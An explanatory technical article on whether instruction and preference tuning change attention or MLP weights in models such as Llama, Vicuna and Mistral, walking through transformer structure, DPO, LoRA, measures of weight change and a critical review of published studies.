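# Attention and MLP weights: which of them carry the changes made by instruction tuning and preference tuning

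## Attention weights, MLP weights and what it means to carry a change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. They then tune it on far less data until it responds to requests in the way people want. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers the network multiplies its inputs by. Nearly all of these weights are in two kinds of module. Attention modules move information between tokens, while feed-forward modules, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), transform the information at each token separately.

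Do attention weights or MLP weights carry the difference between a base model and its tuned version? An early answer was that tuning turns attention heads towards instruction words and MLPs towards users' tasks. How far any such answer is true depends on how the change is measured and what "carry" means. Anyone who tunes only part of a model to save compute must choose which matrices to train, and anyone who wants to merge two tuned models, or undo part of the tuning, needs to know which weights to change.

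### One transformer block

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same layout. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 blocks. Each of its tokens has a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, that passes up through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the modules have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

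Each block adds to the stream twice. If z stands for the vectors of all the tokens and Norm for a rescaling step, then, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write it:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

In each block, the MLP receives the attention module's output, and the next block's attention module receives the output of both.

An attention module consists of heads, 32 per block in this model, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head uses four matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector of the token that is doing the reading into a query. The key matrix W_K turns the vector of every token available for reading into a key. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention pattern: how strongly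 the head reads from each token on this particular input. The value matrix W_V then extracts a vector from each token, the head averages those vectors according to the shares, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream. For token i, leaving out a fixed scaling of the scores:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation separates cleanly into two parts. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those tokens.

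The MLP in a Llama block has three matrices. The gate and up matrices each expand the token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336. A smooth non-linear function (swish) acts on the gate's result, the two sets of 14,336 numbers multiply entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096:

MLP(x) = W_down ( swish(W_gate x) × W_up x )

Each of the 14,336 hidden entries is a neuron. Its slices of the gate and up matrices detect a pattern in the incoming vector. Its slice of the down matrix is the vector it adds to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly the pattern was present. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, so it can respond to something three words back only if an attention head has already brought that information into the current token's vector.

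In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a neuron's detecting weights act as a key, which matches certain kinds of text, and its writing weights as a value, which favours the tokens likely to come next. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers they more often involved a shared topic.

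The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often the token that a neuron's value most favoured was the one that followed in its top fragment. The rate was near zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5 per cent in higher layers. That is thousands of times better than chance, but most neurons still had no match. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a more recent paper on the same idea, calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the layer, which seems about right.

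Even if MLPs store facts and attention retrieves them, training that changes how a model responds but not the facts it stores need not work mainly on attention. An MLP neuron that can detect text about television shows can presumably also detect that the user has asked for a numbered list, and its output need not encode a fact.

### Counting the weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions needed to count the weights in one block of the 8B model.

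| Matrix | Shape | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| All attention | | 41.9 |
| Gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 |
| Up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 |
| Down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 |
| Whole MLP | | 176.2 |

So the MLP holds 81 per cent of the block's weights. In the older design that Geva and colleagues studied, with two MLP matrices and full-sized keys and values, the share was two-thirds. Part of the increase comes from the small key and value matrices in the table. Llama's 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values, four heads to a set, which saves memory when the model runs. This sharing also means that nobody can assign a change in a key matrix to a single head.

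Because the MLP has more weights than attention, comparing the total change in each module can mislead. If tuning changed every weight in the block by the same tiny amount, the MLP would account for 81 per cent of the total squared change, which could be misread as evidence that tuning happens mostly in the MLP. A useful comparison must correct for the number of weights or for their magnitude.

### How tuning changes weights

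Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of prompts and good responses. For each pair, training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. Pretraining uses the same arithmetic on a different kind of text.

In preference tuning, people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers instruction-tune the model, fit a separate reward model that predicts the human judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty (of strength β) for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that doesn't need a separate reward model.

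Their derivation is short. Write π₀ for the starting model, which they call the reference, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The model that best trades reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this says that the reward equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels, so the probabilities of the language model itself can stand in for the reward. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

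L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

averaged over all the pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start the model equals its reference, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

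The reference π₀ is normally a model that has already been through instruction tuning, so subtracting the original base weights from the final weights gives the sum of two different updates. Neither loss contains a term that favours attention or MLPs, so where the change ends up depends on the data, the optimiser and which weights the experimenter freezes.

Freezing is common because of a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W fixed and training a small correction beside it:

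W′ = W + γBA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W but a low rank r, so it can change W along only r directions. The constant γ equals α/r, where the experimenter chooses α. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000 trainable numbers, under one per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million.

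Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention weights, for simplicity and parameter efficiency, they said, and left the MLP to future work. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that many later experimenters copied this choice. The MLP update in any model tuned this way is zero by construction, so it is not evidence of where unrestricted training would have changed the weights.

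LoRA also changes the ratio of MLP to attention parameters. A rank-r correction to a weight matrix has r × (rows + columns) parameters, so at equal rank the MLP corrections in a Llama-3.1-8B block have only about twice as many parameters as the attention corrections, compared with four times for the full weights. Thinking Machines reports totals of 0.49 billion for the MLPs and 0.25 billion for attention across the whole model at rank 256, so an MLP-only experiment trains more parameters than an attention-only experiment at the same rank.

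### Three meanings of "carry"

To say that a module carries the change can mean that its weights moved a lot, that its new weights are enough to reproduce the new behaviour, or that the behaviour fails without them. These are claims about size, sufficiency and necessity, and they are easy to confuse.

The size of the weight change is the easiest to measure. The update ΔW is the tuned weights minus the base weights, and dividing its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the base weights gives the relative weight change. This ratio corrects for the MLP's larger size, but it does not measure how the update affects the model's output. For example, doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every attention score and model output unchanged, even though the query matrix has a relative change of 100 per cent. A small change can also have a large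 effect if it alters weights to which the output is sensitive.

To test sufficiency, an experimenter copies a module's tuned weights into the base model and checks how much of the tuned behaviour returns. Sun and colleagues call this weight patching. To test necessity, the experimenter removes something from the tuned model and checks what breaks. The two tests often disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Their guide covers activations, the numbers a module computes while running, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

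Suppose tuning changes an early neuron so that it marks requests for a list, and changes a later head so that it responds to the mark. Copying either change alone into the base model would have no effect, and undoing either one in the tuned model would remove the behaviour, so each change is necessary but not sufficient. If tuning instead made the same change in two heads, either of which could produce the behaviour alone, each change would be sufficient but not necessary. Something close to this second case occurs in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables, or ablates, the head that normally produces the effect. In one study they cite, the compensation came to about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so an ablation would have shown less than a third of the head's real contribution.

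Ablation has another weakness as a way to study tuning. Disabling a head removes everything it does, including what it already did in the base model. If a head copies names in both the base and tuned models, disabling it will break a tuned behaviour that depends on names, even if tuning never changed the head. Putting the module's base weights back into the tuned model is a better test of whether the *change* was necessary. When a paper reports that a component is "critical", it is worth checking whether the experiment disabled the component or restored its base weights.

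Sufficiency tests can mislead in a similar way if they copy a module's output instead of its weights. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Inserting the neuron's output from a run on "Nobel Peace" into a run on random words brings back "Prize" even though the head has not been restored, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Sun and colleagues make a related point about tuned models, that a component can look decisive because it gathers and amplifies signals from earlier components, even though the weights that produce those signals are elsewhere.

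### Same weights, different attention

A change in activations is most easily mistaken for a change in weights in attention heads, because attention patterns are easy to plot. A head's pattern depends on both its weights W_Q and W_K and the contents of the residual stream, x. A change in x can therefore change the pattern even when all the head's weights stay the same.

In a toy example, a prompt contains the words "Translate" and "river", and an attention head reads from them at the position where the answer will begin. We ignore all other tokens. The residual stream has only two coordinates, which are large for concrete nouns and for requests, respectively. The head's query is (1, 2), and its key matrix is the identity.

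In the base model, the vector for "Translate" is (0, 0) and the vector for "river" is (2, 0). Their scores are 0 and 2, which softmax turns into shares of 12 and 88 per cent, so the head reads mostly from "river". Suppose tuning changes an MLP in an earlier block so that it detects requests and writes a 2 into the second coordinate at "Translate". The vector for "Translate" becomes (0, 2) and its score rises to 4, while the score for "river" stays at 2. The shares are now 88 and 12 per cent, so the head reads mostly from "Translate", even though its own weights have not changed.

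Comparing attention maps would show a large change in the head, even though the relative change in its weights is zero. Copying the head's tuned weights into the base model would therefore do nothing, whereas copying the MLP's weights would switch the head's attention to the tuned pattern. Disabling the head in the tuned model would remove any behaviour that depended on attending to "Translate". Copying the head's output from the tuned model into the base model might well restore that behaviour, and a careless reader would then attribute to the head what the MLP had learned. Conversely, if tuning alters only W_V or W_O, the head's attention map stays the same but the information it moves changes.

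Elhage and colleagues worked out the general form of this for small models without MLPs, where one head's output alters the queries or keys of a later head. MLPs write to the same stream, so the algebra extends to them, and an experiment on attention sinks shows the effect in a real model. Many heads in trained transformers put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first block's MLP output at the beginning-of-text token in Llama 3 8B removed the sinks, even though the heads' weights were unchanged.

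*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) fits with this. It reports that sinks appear consistently in the layers after the first token's vector abruptly grows in size. The two results show that this route exists in full-sized models and that its effect can be very large. Neither comes from comparing a base model with a tuned one, so they don't show how much of tuning's effect on attention happens by this route.

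A difference between two attention maps is evidence of a change somewhere before the softmax. For a head in the twentieth block of Llama-3.1-8B, that change could be in the head's own query and key matrices or anywhere in the nineteen blocks below. Together these contain about 4.1 billion weights, four-fifths of them in MLPs.

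## What changed inside LLaMA and Mistral after instruction tuning

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023; final version presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in June 2024) gave the early answer that tuning turns attention heads towards instruction words and MLPs towards users' tasks. Wu and colleagues compared Meta's LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Mistral with its tuned version, Mistral-Instruct.

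These models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards, but researchers still rely on the result. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, a study of how repeated words affect base and tuned models, Ren and Wang (2026) cite it as a sign of "deep representational changes rather than superficial formatting shifts", though the measurements behind it support a much more modest claim.

### Reliance on instruction words

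Before looking at any module, Wu and colleagues checked whether a tuned model's responses depend more on the instruction. They defined the importance of a prompt word n for a response token m as the drop in that token's probability when the word's embedding (its starting vector) becomes zero:

I(n, m) = p(token m | whole prompt) − p(token m | prompt without word n)

Rerunning the model with each word removed would be slow, so they approximated the drop with a gradient. If eₙ is the embedding of word n, I(n, m) is roughly the gradient of the token's probability with respect to eₙ, multiplied by eₙ. Even with this shortcut, one prompt and response took about 100 seconds on two graphics cards.

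They then normalised the scores and computed an "importance density" for each prompt word, which is higher when the word influences more response tokens. They marked the instruction sentences by hand in prompts from three public datasets. Vicuna's average density on the instruction words was higher than LLaMA's in all three, and the difference was statistically significant in two.

Important instruction words don't always score highly when the response is good. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Vicuna successfully rewrites a wordy sentence to make it clearer, but "Rewrite" has little influence on the response. The only instruction words with much influence are "The sentence you". Wu and colleagues trust the score here and take it as a sign that Vicuna was using its general language-modelling ability and only appeared to follow the instruction. They also report a case where the score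 fails. Vicuna answers a question about automation and jobs by repeating the question's wording over and over, and the instruction words score highly because the model is copying them. Wu and colleagues suggest that future versions of the score should detect repetition.

Even where the score works as intended, it can't distinguish the effects of changes to attention from those of changes to MLPs. The gradient passes through every module between the prompt and the response, so tuning could have raised the density by changing either type of module.

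### Word pairs in the attention heads

To study attention separately, Wu and colleagues looked at each head's query and key matrices. A head's score for word a reading from word b is a dot product, so it is a sum over the coordinates of the query and key vectors. There are 128 coordinates per head in a LLaMA model of this size. If E[a] is the embedding of word a, and q_d and k_d are the weights that produce coordinate d of the query and the key, then

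score(a, b) ∝ Σ_d (E[a] · q_d)(E[b] · k_d)

Earlier researchers had listed the word pairs with the highest total score for each head. Wu and colleagues found those lists redundant and instead took, for each coordinate, the 100 words whose embeddings gave the largest query value and the 100 that gave the largest key value.

That makes 10,000 possible pairs, most of them meaningless, because a single coordinate usually responds to several unrelated things. So they kept a pair only if its two words were similar enough according to GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Each word's threshold was its average similarity to 1,000 common words plus 1.96 standard deviations, and they applied the higher of the two words' thresholds to the pair. They then described each head by the pairs that came up most often across its coordinates.

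One coordinate in a late layer of LLaMA mostly links computing words, such as "icon" with "keyboard". In Vicuna, the same coordinate also links "GPU" with "motherboard" and "mongo" with "orden", but no longer links "convinced" with "confused". Wu and colleagues concede that the new relations may not be valid. They also say that single pairs often make sense, but a head's full list of pairs does not form a clear concept.

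Wu and colleagues compared each head's top 100 pairs before and after tuning. The lists differed more in later layers. In the last layer of LLaMA, the 32 heads kept between 60 and 74 per cent of their pairs, about two-thirds on average. Wu and colleagues call this a significant modification, but it's hard to judge without a baseline. If many pairs are nearly tied, tiny changes in the weights can push enough of them out of the top 100 to change the list noticeably. Two Vicunas tuned separately on the same data would have provided a useful baseline.

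Wu and colleagues used a different test for the claim about instruction words. They compared 45 verbs that are common in instructions, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, they found the heads in which the number of pairs containing that verb had changed, and calculated the share of those heads that had gained pairs. If tuning had no consistent effect on a verb, about half of those heads should gain pairs and half should lose them.

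| Model family | Layers | Instruction verbs (%) | Common verbs (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1–8 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 0.005 |
| LLaMA | 9–16 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 0.133 |
| LLaMA | 17–24 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 0.879 |
| LLaMA | 25–32 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 0.486 |
| Mistral | 1–8 | 68.9 | 52.7 | 0.011 |
| Mistral | 9–16 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 0.670 |
| Mistral | 17–24 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 0.064 |
| Mistral | 25–32 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 0.570 |

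In both families, the gain for instruction verbs reaches the usual threshold of p = 0.05 only in the first eight layers. The September 2023 abstract placed the effect in "the lower and middle layers", which the table supports only weakly, and the NAACL abstract doesn't mention specific layers. Wu and colleagues note that instruction verbs gained in every layer group of Mistral and suggest that this may be why it follows instructions better, but three of those four gains could easily be noise. The last layers of LLaMA, where the word lists changed most, show no gain for instruction verbs.

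Even if tuning has no effect, eight tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625. The LLaMA result passes at this threshold, but the Mistral result does not. Bonferroni's correction is strict, however, and both results pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results. The effect also appeared in the same eight layers of two separately trained families, which adds some support. The statistical case for a change in the early layers is therefore reasonable.

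The effect is probably small. The values for individual common verbs have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If every changed head were equally likely to gain or lose pairs, a spread that wide would imply only about three changed heads per verb, out of the 256 heads in eight layers. The difference of 16 points would then amount to about half a head per verb. The real number could be larger, because verbs may differ in ways that widen the spread. The p-values are also probably too low, because the verbs are not independent. For example, "write" and "create" have related embeddings, so one change to one head can affect both.

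The method is also less reliable in the deeper layers than in the early ones, where it found an effect. Wu and colleagues scored words by their input embeddings, which are close to what a head in the first block receives. A head in block 25 receives a residual stream to which 24 attention modules and 24 MLPs have already added their outputs, so the words that best match its query weights may have little to do with its actual inputs. The null results in deeper layers therefore don't show that the heads there stayed the same.

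The similarity filter may matter even more. To follow an instruction, a head would presumably need to read from "translate" at the position where the answer begins, and the token at that position might be a line break or a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Such a token would have low GloVe similarity to "translate", so the filter would discard the pair and keep only pairs of related words. An increase in pairs containing "write" might therefore mean only that a head links "write" more strongly to similar words, which would not show that it picks out instructions.

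The method also ignores the value and output matrices, so it can't detect a change in what a head moves from the tokens it attends to. One advantage over plotting attention patterns is that it works from the weights, so a change in an earlier MLP can't be mistaken for a change in the head.

### Concepts in the MLP output weights

For the MLPs, Wu and colleagues started from the idea, due to Geva and colleagues, that each neuron's writing weights store a pattern. Single neurons tend to mix several meanings, so they looked for directions that many neurons share. They took the matrix of writing weights, W_down in the notation for Llama, subtracted the mean of each column to get W̃, and computed

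C = W̃ᵀW̃

The eigenvectors of C are the principal directions of the weights, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. Wu and colleagues kept the top 300 directions in each layer. For each direction, they listed the 15 words whose output embeddings pointed furthest along it. The words came from a vocabulary they built from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version) then summarised each list as a concept, or answered "Cannot Tell" if no concept covered more than half of the words. It named a concept for about 60 per cent of the directions in Vicuna's middle layers. It later listed the user tasks that each concept could serve and assigned the concept to one linguistic level: phonology (sounds), morphology (word structure), syntax or semantics. Because one concept can serve several tasks, the task percentages add up to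 more than 100.

| Category | LLaMA (%) | Vicuna (%) | p-value | Mistral (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.5 | 53.5 | 0.015 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 0.195 |
| Coding | 28.6 | 29.5 | 0.035 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 0.00001 |
| Maths | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.519 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| Translation | 26.3 | 25.3 | 0.041 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 0.235 |
| Phonology | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.067 |
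| Morphology | 16.8 | 17.2 | 0.422 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 0.065 |
| Syntax | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.255 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 0.145 |
| Semantics | 74.7 | 74.7 | 0.939 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 0.416 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that tuning "rotates" the MLPs' existing knowledge towards user tasks without changing its distribution over linguistic levels. Their results support the second claim well, since no linguistic level changed significantly in either family. The pattern across layers was also similar in LLaMA and Vicuna, with semantic concepts most common in the middle layers and morphological ones in the early and late layers.

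The first half is less certain, because no task's share changed by much more than two percentage points. The 32 layers have 9,600 directions, and if ChatGPT could name about 60 per cent of them throughout, the rise in coding concepts in LLaMA is fewer than 50 concepts, or one or two per layer.

With eight tests per family, the Bonferroni threshold is again 0.00625, and none of the three significant LLaMA results meets it. None would pass even if only the four task categories counted as tests. The Mistral results for coding and maths pass. Mistral's writing share fell slightly, and its fall in translation was not significant, so coding is the only task whose share rose significantly in both families before correction.

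Wu and colleagues suggest that writing concepts did not rise in Mistral because the base model was already good at language modelling. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also suggest that translation concepts fell in Vicuna because it had forgotten some of its multilingual knowledge, but a fall of one percentage point at p = 0.041 is weak evidence for that.

The p-values also support only a narrow conclusion. Wu and colleagues repeated the labelling five times to allow for randomness in ChatGPT's answers, and the spreads in their table appear to come from those repetitions. A small p-value therefore means that the difference between two particular sets of weights is larger than the noise in ChatGPT's labels. It doesn't mean that another model tuned on other conversations would change in the same way, because the sample for that question is only two pairs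 of models, and repeating the labelling doesn't enlarge it.

The labels are loose. ChatGPT judged nearly every concept suitable for writing, so Wu and colleagues divided that task into daily, literary and professional writing and counted a concept if it fitted any of them. The concept "words starting with 'the'" counts as a writing concept. One list that ChatGPT called "programming tasks or actions" includes "pickleball" and "giveaway", and a list of "Indonesian words" includes "vacuum" and "chihuahua". The words in both lists seem to share letters at least as much as meaning.

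Principal directions are also an unstable basis for comparison. The top 300 account for only 22.5 per cent of the variance in the writing weights, and reaching 80 per cent takes almost half of all the directions. With the variance spread so evenly, many neighbouring directions must have nearly equal eigenvalues, so a very small change in the weights can turn their eigenvectors into mixtures of each other. Their word lists would then change even though the MLP computed almost the same thing as before. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, and flipping it replaces the 15 words at one end of the direction with the 15 at the other.

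The logit lens, which reads a direction through the model's output embeddings, can also miss what the direction does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its activations. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, these vectors worked outside the part of the space that the logit lens can decode. Instruction tuning raised their average accuracy over twelve tasks by 0.07 to 0.21 but did not change that conclusion. If tuning also altered MLP directions of this kind, ChatGPT's labels would not reveal the change.

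Like the attention method, this one covers only part of the module. It leaves out the gate and up matrices, which determine when a neuron fires, so if tuning changed only those matrices, the principal directions and all the labels would stay the same.

### From two trends to a division of labour

People often cite these results as if they showed that attention does one job and the MLPs another. Wu and colleagues lean this way in their own discussion. They say their findings on instruction words support the practice of training attention first with LoRA, and their MLP findings show the advantage of training all the weights.

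The two measurements can't be compared directly, however, because one is the share of changed heads that gained pairs for a verb and the other is the share of labelled directions that ChatGPT rated useful for a task. A rise of 16 points in the first and two points in the second doesn't mean that attention changed more. Wu and colleagues also applied each test to only one module, so MLP neurons might also respond more strongly to instruction verbs after tuning, and the value and output matrices of attention heads might also favour coding words.

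More importantly, the study does not connect the changes to behaviour. Wu and colleagues disabled no heads and swapped no weights between models. A direct test of their attention claim would put LLaMA's query and key matrices back into the first eight layers of Vicuna and check whether it still followed instructions. Without such a test, the extra word pairs could either cause instruction following or be a by-product of training on text full of words like "write" and "create". Later researchers have run causal tests on other models. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) included ablations in a comparison of how base and tuned models handle prompts that contradict what they learned in pretraining. Sun and colleagues transplanted weights and traced instruction following to shallow components whose signals are then gathered by mid-layer heads.

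The study also covers only instruction tuning. Wu and colleagues say they did not examine reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they encourage others to apply their tools to models tuned that way. The paper therefore provides no evidence about preference tuning, though the models most people use have been through both stages.

I think the finding that query and key weights in the early layers shifted towards instruction verbs is small but fairly secure. The evidence that MLP output weights shifted slightly towards coding is suggestive.

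### Attention patterns in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied some of the same models but compared attention patterns instead of weights. They used LLaMA and two tuned versions of it, Vicuna and Alpaca. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses generated by GPT-3. They tested each model with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger Alpaca themselves.

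Their text came from five English science articles with about 30 short sentences each. For every sentence they averaged the attention patterns over all the heads in a layer, which gives a matrix whose row i contains the shares with which word i reads from the words available to it. They measured the difference between two such matrices, A and B, as

D(A, B) = ½ Σᵢ [KL(Aᵢ‖Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ‖Aᵢ)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. (Gao and colleagues call D the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a symmetrised KL.)

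Unlike Wu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had a baseline. They compared two 13B versions of Vicuna that were trained on the same data with the same strategy, with only minor differences in text separators and in how the loss was computed. They treated the divergence between these versions as the amount that a trivial change in training can produce.

By that standard, instruction tuning changed attention on ordinary sentences very little. Only the 13B Vicuna differed from its base model by more than the baseline. Moving from a 7B to a 13B model made a much clearer difference in all three families. Gao and colleagues also tested how well each model's attention predicted where readers' eyes moved, as a percentage of how well other readers predicted it. Size again made more difference than tuning. For native English speakers, the 13B LLaMA scored 55.7 per cent, the 13B Vicuna 54.3 and the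 65B LLaMA 64.1.

The effect of tuning was clearer when the prompt contained an instruction. Gao and colleagues put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before each sentence and measured how much the attention among the sentence's own words changed. The base LLaMA model already responded to these prefixes, especially in its shallower layers, so some sensitivity to instructions comes from pretraining. This response shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna.

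To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, they also tried a prefix of five random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." With it, Alpaca and Vicuna did not differ significantly from LLaMA in most layers. This control makes it fairly convincing that, in these models, tuning made attention in the deep layers more sensitive to instructions in particular.

Gao and colleagues measured attention only within the original sentence, so they don't show that tuned heads attend more to the instruction. They recorded attention while the models processed the sentence, and they note that it could differ at later steps of a response. Averaging over heads could also hide a large change in a few of them.

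The effect that Wu and colleagues found in the first eight layers is compatible with the one Gao and colleagues found in the deep layers. As in the toy example with "Translate" and "river", a change to early weights could have altered the attention patterns of deep heads whose own weights stayed the same. Tuning may equally have changed the deep heads' query and key weights in ways that can't be detected from input embeddings. Gao and colleagues didn't compare weights, so their data fit either explanation.

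## How far the weights of each module move

Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's shows whether a head's own weights changed, which attention maps can't show. Researchers have done this for several families of open models and found the two sets of weights very close. In the Llama models where they compared the two module types, MLP matrices moved further on average than attention matrices. This is weak evidence of which module carries the new behaviour, because of both how the measures work and how the usual optimiser computes its steps.

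### Five measures of an update

Take a matrix W with n entries, its tuned version W′ and the update ΔW = W′ − W. The simplest measure is the mean absolute change:

mean absolute change = (1/n) Σ |ΔWᵢⱼ|

A change of 0.001 may be large in a matrix of tiny weights and negligible in another. The relative weight change allows for this:

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

The norm ‖W‖ is called the Frobenius norm, so many papers call ρ the relative Frobenius distance.

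Cosine similarity treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

cos(W, W′) = Σ Wᵢⱼ W′ᵢⱼ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

The cosine similarity between a matrix before and after tuning ignores overall scale. Multiplying every weight by 1.05 gives a relative change ρ of 5 per cent but a cosine of exactly 1. If tuning leaves the norm of the matrix unchanged, the cosine equals 1 − ρ²/2 and gives no information beyond ρ. A relative change of 10 per cent then gives a cosine of 0.995, which can make a sizeable change look trivial.

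To compare modules, researchers often report each one's share of the total squared change:

share(M) = ‖ΔW_M‖² / Σ ‖ΔW‖², summed over all modules

They use squares because squared norms add up across matrices and plain norms don't.

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and each singular value in Σ is the strength with which the matrix maps an input direction to the corresponding output direction. The rank of an update ΔW is the number of independent directions it uses, which equals its number of nonzero singular values. LoRA caps the rank at r, whereas unrestricted training almost always gives full rank because small random differences keep every singular value at least slightly above zero.

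The stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the update ΔW, is more informative than the rank. An update with one singular value of 3 and nine of 1 has a rank of 10 but a stable rank of 2. Doubling the update changes neither number, so neither measures how far the weights moved.

### A uniform change in Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose tuning moves every weight in one block of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.0005, some up and some down, and the typical (root-mean-square) base weight is 0.02 in attention and 0.01 in the MLP. These sizes are invented, but module types do differ in this way.

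| Measure | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 41.9 | 176.2 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Squared change | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Share of squared change | 19% | 81% |
| Relative weight change | 2.5% | 5% |

The 81 per cent only reflects the MLP's share of the block's weights. The mean absolute change is the same in attention and the MLP, but the relative change is twice as large in the MLP, even though training treated every weight the same way.

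If the MLP in this model accounted for 90 per cent of the squared change, its squared change would be 9 times that of attention, compared with 4.2 times for a uniform change. The typical MLP weight would then have moved about 1.5 times as far as the typical attention weight, a much smaller difference than a reader might expect from the 90 per cent share.

### Adam and the size of a change

Under plain gradient descent, a weight moves in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The distance it travels would then be a rough guide to how much the loss depended on it. But most developers train language models with Adam or its close variant AdamW, which remove most of this information. For a weight w with gradient g and learning rate η, Adam computes

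m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

apart from a correction that matters only in the early steps. Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a weight's gradients were a thousand times larger, m and √v would both be a thousand times larger and the step would stay the same.

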